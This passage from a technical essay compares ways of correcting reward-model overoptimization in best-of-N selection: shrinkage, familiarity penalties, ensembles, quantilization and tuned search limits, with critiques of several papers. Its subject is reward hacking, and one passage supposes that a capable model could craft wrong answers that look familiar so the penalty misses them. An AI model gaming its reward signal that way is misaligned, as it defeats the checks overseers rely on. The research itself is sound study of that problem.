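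Gao and colleagues point out that normal errors independent of quality can't produce this fall, because the true gain would then be a fixed share B of the gain in score. In the experiments, the score grew roughly in proportion to d while the true gain leveled off and then declined, so the share shrank as the search got stronger. An estimate of B from small searches would have been too high for large ones. The correction therefore has to grow faster than the score, but a nonlinear version of shrinkage could do this without using N.

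When Gao and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers, the gain followed d(α − β ln d). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

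Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 training comparisons. For each reward model, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the largest true gain. This peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward models, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. More comparisons therefore make a larger search worthwhile, but with quickly diminishing returns.

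In their proof, the reward model assigns each answer its posterior mean given the comparisons, so extra optimization can't reduce the average true value. The gain levels off when the comparisons provide no more information. A trained reward model doesn't have this guarantee.

More recent tests show that accuracy need not fall as N grows. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, there was no statistically supported fall in accuracy with any of them, either on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, or on the harder MATH-500. The one clear fall occurred when a reward model called Tulu was given MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. Putting a placeholder where the question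 would go largely removed the fall, so the unusual input format may have been partly responsible.

They also analyzed public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code. Large reward models can also fail. Selecting the best of 32 answers with a 340-billion-parameter model was 7.6 points worse than picking at random.

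### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty on reward models that do fail. They assume that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike the ones it normally sees. To detect such answers, they use a second network:

1. Collect typical answers from the language model. No one has to mark them right or wrong.
2. Run each answer through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting features, the numbers with which the reward model represents the answer internally.
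3. Train a smaller network to predict these features.
4. Score each new answer with the reward model, and subtract a penalty proportional to the squared error of the smaller network's prediction.

The smaller network predicts familiar answers well and unfamiliar ones badly, so unfamiliar answers get a larger penalty. The penalized score resembles a lower confidence bound, with prediction error in place of a standard error.

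The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and N ranged from 1 to 512. The smaller network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. Yu and colleagues then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult tasks outside mathematics. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

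| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues describe penalized accuracy as improving steadily with N, but it drops by 1.5 points in their figures. They report a 15.5 percent improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares the penalized method at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the improvement is 13 percent, or 9.6 points.

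The BigBench-Hard result is better evidence about the reward model than about the penalty. At N = 512, adding the reward model's score to the penalty cut accuracy in half, from 22.1 to 11.0 percent. The highest-scoring answers were right only 1.7 percent of the time, very likely less often than random answers, so a very high score was evidence against an answer. Independent errors can't make selection worse than random, so large positive errors must have been concentrated on wrong answers. A chooser with a sample of answers marked right or wrong would have learned to ignore the score or even to count it negatively. A large penalty gets a similar result only because it outweighs the score.

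"Penalty alone" has no score left to correct, so it is a rival score that ranks answers by familiarity. Yu and colleagues report that on one GSM8K problem, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. They note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some don't present it in the required format. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers that follow the format.

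In Bayesian terms, familiar answers seem to have a higher prior mean on these tasks, apart from any difference in how reliable their scores are. A good shrinkage rule would account for this too, by estimating from marked answers how much the chance of being right falls as the prediction error rises. It wouldn't have to treat the error as a measure of uncertainty.

Other results also suggest that the prediction error is a useful signal rather than a proper standard error. A larger network predicted the reward model's features about twice as accurately, but its best accuracy on GSM8K was about 80 percent, compared with about 82 percent for simpler networks. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger network also learned to predict unfamiliar answers, so its errors no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

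### The best weight and the size of the search

Yu and colleagues rescaled the score and the penalty to have the same spread, then varied the weight on the penalty. They write the rule as the score minus λ times the penalty, but λ = 1 in their results means using the penalty alone. The figures therefore make sense only if λ is a mixing weight, with 1 − λ on the score. A weight of 0.8 then subtracts four units of penalty for each unit of score. The GSM8K results, in percent, were:

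| Weight on the penalty | Penalty per unit of score | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512, random network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1.0 | No score used | 81.3 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

The last column shows results for an older version of the method, in which the smaller network learns to predict the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features. It helped much less at N = 512 and lowered the best accuracy at every weight. A penalty has to target the answers that the reward model overrates, and subtracting more from unusual answers isn't enough.

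Increasing the weight from 0 to 0.8 added 3.2 points to the best accuracy and 9.8 points to the accuracy at N = 512, so the penalty helped more in larger searches. But the best weight was 0.8 in both columns. Yu and colleagues also report that weights of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best at most values of N, so their experiments don't show that the best weight grows with N.

The tests also do not rule out modest growth in the penalty coefficient as N increases. Under the union bound with a 5 percent failure rate, the coefficient rises by about 35 percent between N = 8 and N = 512. The tests were too coarse to detect such a change, because moving from a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 increases the penalty per unit of score by 167 percent. Best accuracy also differs by only 0.6 points between those two weights, which is about the margin of error that Yu and colleagues report for the combined method.

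### Why the weight is constant in the theorem

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model, where an answer is a list of numbers, y, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Some directions in the space of these lists are familiar and the rest are unfamiliar. The true value μ is a weighted sum of the familiar part of y. The reward model has the right weights for that part but adds a weighted sum of the unfamiliar part, which I will call z:

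score = μ + w·z

The second term is the error. If the smaller network has trained only on familiar directions, it matches its target in those directions, but its original random weights still determine its output in unfamiliar ones. Its prediction error is therefore roughly proportional to ‖z‖, the length of z, so λ‖z‖ can serve as the penalty.

A weighted sum w·z can't exceed ‖w‖·‖z‖. If λ is at least ‖w‖ and the penalty measures ‖z‖ exactly, no answer's penalized score exceeds its true value. With c the chosen answer and b the best one,

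μ(c) ≥ penalized score of c ≥ penalized score of b = μ(b) + w·z(b) − λ‖z(b)‖

If the two parts of y are independent, the unfamiliar part does not affect which answer is best, so w·z(b) averages zero. Average regret is then at most λ times the average length of z. Neither λ nor this limit depends on N, while the true value of the best answer grows with N. In a large enough search, the regret becomes a negligible share of that value.

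The union bound isn't needed because the penalty covers the largest error an answer with a given z could have, not just reasonably likely errors.

The proof shows that a constant weight can be enough, but it uses a model in which plain best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. When the model's parts are independent, true values and errors are both normal, and the average true value of the highest-scoring answer is √B times that of the best answer. The theorem therefore applies where true value rises more slowly, while the experiments set out to prevent it from falling.

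The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose there are 1,000 unfamiliar directions, each with a variance of one, and the true value and the error both have a standard deviation of one. The smallest λ the theorem allows is then 1, which guarantees an average regret of at most about 32, but the best of 512 answers is worth only 3.04. By direct calculation, plain selection gets an answer worth 2.15 on average, and penalized selection gets one worth about 1.92. Nearly all answers have a ‖z‖ close to 32, so the penalty contains little information about which ones have large errors and mostly adds noise.

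The experiments differ from the theorem in two other ways. First, the penalty is the squared prediction error, not the error's length. Second, the smaller network trains on ordinary answers from the same language model that supplies the candidates, whereas the theorem assumes that the candidates have an unfamiliar part and the training answers don't.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

An earlier approach trains several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores:

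- Take the mean.
- Take the lowest score, which is maximin over the ensemble.
- Take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance between members.

They point out that the mean isn't conservative, because one member that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up. The lowest score avoids this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. Ensembles require considerable extra memory and computation, however, so in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Ton and colleagues look for an estimate of uncertainty that needs less of both.

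None of these rules can detect an error that all the members share. Suppose each of k members has errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ. The mean score then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

but the members' disagreement reveals only the part σ²(1 − ρ). Adding members reduces the private errors and leaves the shared part, ρσ², as large as before.

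If an ensemble has five members, each with an error standard deviation of σ = 1 and a correlation between errors of ρ = 0.5, the error variance of their mean score is 0.6. When the true values have a standard deviation of one, the correct shrinkage factor is therefore 0.63. Estimating the error from the members' disagreement alone would give a variance of 0.1 and a factor of 0.91. With 512 answers, the highest-scoring answer's mean score overstates its true value by 1.44 on average, and shrinking by the 0.91 factor would reduce that overstatement by only 0.35.

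Averaging still improves the choice, raising the winner's average value from 2.15 with a single reward model to 2.40. The lowest score does slightly worse than the mean here because it is a noisier measure of quality. It is better suited to occasional large errors that affect only some of the reward models, such as a glitch that inflates the score from one in five.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles reduce this kind of failure but don't eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share errors. For instance, reward models trained on similar data may all learn to prefer long answers. Penalizing unfamiliar answers could catch some errors that the whole ensemble makes, but it would miss a wrong answer that looks ordinary.

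### Lower bounds compared with posterior means

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, test a standard lower confidence bound. Their reward model is a weighted sum of features from a pretrained language model. They estimate the weights from human comparisons, allowing some people to be more reliable judges than others, and derive a confidence interval for each answer's reward. They then choose the answer whose interval has the highest lower end.

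They report that in various settings this does better than choosing the highest estimated reward. They also prove that, if the weighted sum is the right form of model, the method's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If the features omit something that matters, more comparisons narrow the intervals without correcting the error.

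Choosing the highest estimated reward is also a weak baseline, because Liu and colleagues estimate rewards by likelihood, without a prior. In the earlier example with 50 careful and 50 rough estimates, a well-chosen penalty on raw scores doubled the average true value of the choice, but shrinkage did slightly better. Beating an unshrunken estimate therefore doesn't show that pessimism is better than shrinkage. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compare a lower bound with a posterior mean for the same reward model.

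Shrinkage and penalized scoring would be simple to compare on questions with checkable answers. Researchers could mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, fit a model that predicts the probability that an answer is right from its reward model score and the prediction error, and choose the answer with the highest predicted probability on new questions. If a penalized score still gave higher accuracy, especially on unfamiliar tasks, that would be good evidence that pessimism helps beyond shrinkage.

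### Small models and checkable answers

A math answer is either right or wrong, so no answer can be far better than an ordinary right one. This favors a penalty on unfamiliar answers, because avoiding them loses nothing as long as a familiar right answer is available. Someone choosing among research proposals or product designs may be looking for the rare option that is much better than the rest, which may well look unfamiliar. Accuracy on GSM8K can't measure how much they would lose by rejecting it.

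A score also can't be checked as a forecast against correctness unless it is a probability, and Yu and colleagues' penalized scores are not probabilities. Their experiments therefore show whether the penalty leads to better choices, but not whether it removes the expected disappointment.

The candidates were ordinary samples from a 3-billion-parameter model. Best-of-512 will almost never return an answer that this model would produce once in a million attempts, but reinforcement learning can make such answers common. A more capable model might also write wrong answers designed to look familiar to the scorer. The prediction error would then be low on the answers that need a penalty, so increasing λ wouldn't help.

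## Limiting the search instead of raising the penalty

A penalty doesn't screen out a bad option that looks reliable. Someone worried about such options can leave the scores unchanged and select less strongly, by comparing fewer options or picking at random among the high scorers.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, turned this idea into an exact rule called quantilization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the rule starts from a distribution of actions that the chooser trusts, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. A quantilizer then does the following:

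1. It ranks the actions by score.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

With q = 1 it simply imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and let c(a) be its hidden harm, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Hidden harm can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer picks each action it keeps with probability p(a)/q and never picks the others, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most

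(1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a)

which is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If one ordinary action in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000 decisions. With q = 0.001, the limit is once in 1,000.

The derivation uses no error model, so the guarantee holds even if large errors occur mainly on the worst actions. In the earlier glitch example, one web page in 1,000 scored 10 but was worth −5, and the other pages followed the standard case with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1. All the glitches are in the top 0.1 percent of scores, so they become as common as the guarantee allows:

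| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of picking a glitch | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.18 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5 |

Picking the highest score did best with about 40 pages, where the average true value was 1.27.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. The harm done by the chosen answer can't exceed the total harm of all N answers, which is on average N times the harm of a single answer. This holds however the answer is chosen from the N, including by a penalized score. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit and a higher average score. For normal scores, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten averages 1.54.

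No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score, and *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, an opponent could put all the hidden harm on that action and break the guarantee. Each action's probability is therefore capped, and the average score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get as much probability as their caps allow. If a rule always picks one action, and the trusted distribution gives that action a probability of one in a billion, the harm could be a billion times larger than under the trusted distribution. Adding a bonus for ordinary behavior to the score doesn't solve this, because an agent that maximizes the sum still tends to settle on one action.

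### How much selection is justified

The fraction q can depend on how much hidden harm the trusted distribution does. Suppose that values and scores otherwise follow the standard case, and that the trusted distribution does an average hidden harm of h. Subtracting the largest possible harm, h/q, from the average value of the top fraction q gives a guaranteed value, and the best q makes this as large as possible:

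| Average hidden harm (h) | Best q | Average value before hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 3.6% | 1.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.45% | 2.07 | 1.85 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 2.50 | 2.31 |

The chooser can select more strongly when the score leaves less out. Demski finds this property appealing, and in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he says it informs his intuition that greater certainty about the goal makes stronger optimization safe, but that anything short of perfect certainty justifies only a limited amount of optimization. He adds that this may be wrong, in which case he would like to understand why. He also thinks randomizing helps against an adversary, who can exploit a predictable choice.

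Another argument for limited search is that an agent that rates every possible option tends to choose the ones it is worst at judging. Suppose one option is worth 3 and the agent's rating of it has an error of 0.5, while all the others are worth nothing and their ratings have errors of 2. The good option gets the highest rating about half the time against 10 rivals, but only about 1 percent of the time against 100. A sensible agent might avoid this by thinking of a few good plans instead of rating every plan it could carry out.

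One objection to limiting the search is that a well-calibrated agent gains from searching further. If the agent knows which ratings are rough, shrinkage with m = 0 and τ = 1 reduces the highest rating among the 100 worthless options to about 1.0, while the good option's rating stays at about 2.4. Limiting the search also gives worse results when the model is right. In the standard case, picking at random from the top tenth gives an average true value of 1.24, compared with 2.29 for the highest-rated of a thousand options. Demski accepts that maximizing expected value is best if the agent's probabilities are objectively right, but he doubts that they ever will be. I think a limit makes sense when the search reaches options unlike any whose outcomes the agent has seen, because calibration can't help there.

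MIRI notes that quantilization depends heavily on the trusted distribution and works poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes three decisions and only one combination of actions is harmful, that combination can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The limit on harm also doesn't account for hidden benefits. Ordinary people may do a lot of good that the score doesn't measure, and a quantilizer stops taking most of their actions. *When to use quantilization* points out that if both hidden harms and hidden benefits can be unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution is safe.

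### Finding the point where more search hurts

For best-of-N, the simplest limit is a smaller N. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to find the best N. They present a theorem that as N grows, the average true reward of the chosen answer must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't show that true reward must fall, since it allows a steady rise.

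The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded, nonnegative true reward. Suppose answers are right if their scores are in the top 0.1 percent or between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is 40 percent for a single answer, rises to 61 percent at N = 3, falls to 5 percent at about N = 45 and rises again to 63 percent at N = 1,000. The conclusion holds if true reward, plotted against score rank, changes direction at most once.

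A fall is certain when the very highest-scoring answers are worth less than what best-of-N already achieves at some smaller N, because the winner comes from ever closer to the top as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where the fall begins the hacking threshold. To find it, write r(u) for the average true reward of answers at score rank u, and use it in place of Q(u) in the earlier formula for the accuracy of best-of-N. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

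∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

For example, suppose an answer at rank u is worth u, except that the top 1 percent of answers are worth nothing. With N answers, the average true reward is N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1). It peaks at 0.81 with 9 or 10 answers and falls to 0.36 with 100. If only the top 0.01 percent are worthless, the peak rises to 0.98 and moves to about 100 answers. Making the faulty region a hundred times smaller therefore increases the best number of answers only about tenfold.

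Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from data:

1. Collect answers that have both a reward model score and a true score.
2. Replace each reward model score with its rank, from 0 to 1.
3. Use the true scores to estimate the integral above for different values of N.
4. Find the N at which it is zero, and round to a whole number.

The same method can tune two alternatives to best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws a fixed number of answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), so the pick is random at λ = 0 and almost always the top-scoring answer when λ is very large. At the best λ, true reward and score rank are uncorrelated among the answers soft best-of-N would pick. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and picks the top-scoring one. The resulting distribution of answers closely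 approximates the one that maximizes average score for a given KL divergence.

A synthetic test used 60,000 answers from a small language model to one prompt. The true score equaled the reward model's score except among the highest scorers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. When this fault was confined to the top 5 percent, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 answers upward. A more realistic test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained to imitate a larger one whose scores were treated as the true scores. The small models scored 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. When the small model's scores consistently conflicted with the larger one's, the best λ was zero.

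HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Any faults the judge shares with the everyday reward model will remain after tuning. The calibration also gives one setting for many prompts, although the best N may differ between them.

Anyone with this data could also use it to correct the scores. In the example where the top 1 percent of answers are worthless, the true scores would show this, and the chooser could take the highest-scoring answer below the 99th percentile. With 1,000 answers, the choice would be worth 0.99 on average, compared with 0.81 for best-of-N at its best setting. Tuning N makes more sense when there are too few true scores to estimate how value changes near the top.

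### Limiting how far answers drift

With best-of-N, a larger N improves the chance of finding a good answer but also strengthens the selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two effects. They describe the problem with two numbers:

- ε is the reward model's typical error, or more exactly the square root of its average squared error on the language model's usual answers.
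- C, the coverage coefficient, measures how rare the desired answers are. If a single answer is right with probability p and the goal is a right answer, C is 1/p.

Selecting from N answers can multiply the average squared error by at most N, for the same reason that it can multiply expected harm by at most N. The average error of the chosen answer is therefore at most ε√N. Huang and colleagues prove that in bad cases best-of-N loses about this much true reward, up to logarithmic factors.

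Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies the usual probability of each answer by a weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average one. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in soft best-of-N.) If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. The method then never picks an answer scoring below 0.8, and an answer with a score of 1 becomes ten times as likely as before. It works like a quantilizer that gives more weight to higher scores within the group it keeps.

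To apply the weights, the method draws N answers, estimates the cutoff from their scores, and then considers answers one at a time. It accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts. In the example, this takes about ten tries on average. A larger N makes the cutoff estimate more accurate and the method less likely to run out of answers before accepting one, but it doesn't make the selection stricter.

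These weights maximize the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between a weight and 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the selected answers is at most ε times the square root of the average squared weight. In the example, the average squared weight is 6.7, so the average error is at most 2.6ε for any N.

Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the shortfall in true reward compared with the desired answers is at most a constant times

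ε√C + βC + ε²/β

No term contains N, so accuracy can fall as N grows, but not below this limit. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For best-of-N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best N. If the reward model's typical error became a thousand times smaller, the limit on the shortfall would shrink a thousandfold for their method but only a hundredfold for best-of-N. But the chooser usually doesn't know ε or C, so β still needs tuning.

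They tested the method on GSM8K, on the math and chemistry parts of a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and on MATH, a set of harder math problems. Each cell below shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini, first for their method and then for best-of-N with N = 8,192:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | 0.9, −5.6 | −0.7, −5.6 | 3.4, 3.3 |
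| GEMMA-RM | 5.6, 4.1 | 14.3, 7.6 | 18.4, 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.0, 12.1 | 24.5, 25.4 | 41.5, 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4, 13.1 | 21.1, 16.2 | 26.7, 21.7 |

The limit did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margins of error, about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two. The clearest gain came with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than taking a single answer. The comparison also favors the limit, because they used the best β for their method but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that the differences are small because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal in that case. They expect larger differences on tasks such as grading whole proofs.

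Yu and colleagues, who penalize unfamiliar answers one by one, consider this limit too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to overrate them. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) In the example, an excellent answer that the language model gives once in a million attempts can become at most ten times as likely, so the method would still almost never return it. A penalty could allow that answer if the reward model's score for it were reliable. But the limit would also restrain an answer that the reward model overrates and the network that measures unfamiliarity fails to flag. Yu and colleagues' main results compare their penalty with the plain reward model, so they don't show which approach works better.

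### A trusted baseline or a reliable uncertainty

A search limit requires a baseline distribution whose typical harm is acceptable, while a penalty requires an uncertainty estimate for each option that is larger for the options the score overrates. In the glitch example, a quantilizer limited the damage without recognizing glitches, which an ordinary penalty couldn't do. But a chooser who could recognize glitches would average a true value of 2.29 from a thousand pages, compared with 1.39 for the best quantilizer in the table.

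The baseline is easier to check because the chooser can draw ordinary options from it and examine them. If none of n examined options is harmful, the chooser can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful options is below about 3/n. To keep the rate below 1 percent after selection with q = 0.1, the baseline rate must be below 0.1 percent, so the chooser must examine about 3,000 options and find none harmful. With q = 0.001, the number rises to about 300,000. The chooser must also be able to recognize harm, and the examined options must come from the same source as those in the actual search.

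The two approaches can also work together. A chooser can shrink or penalize the scores first and then pick at random from the top fraction. Better scores raise the average value of the actions in that fraction, and the quantilizer's limit on harm holds even if the correction is wrong, because the limit doesn't depend on the ranking.
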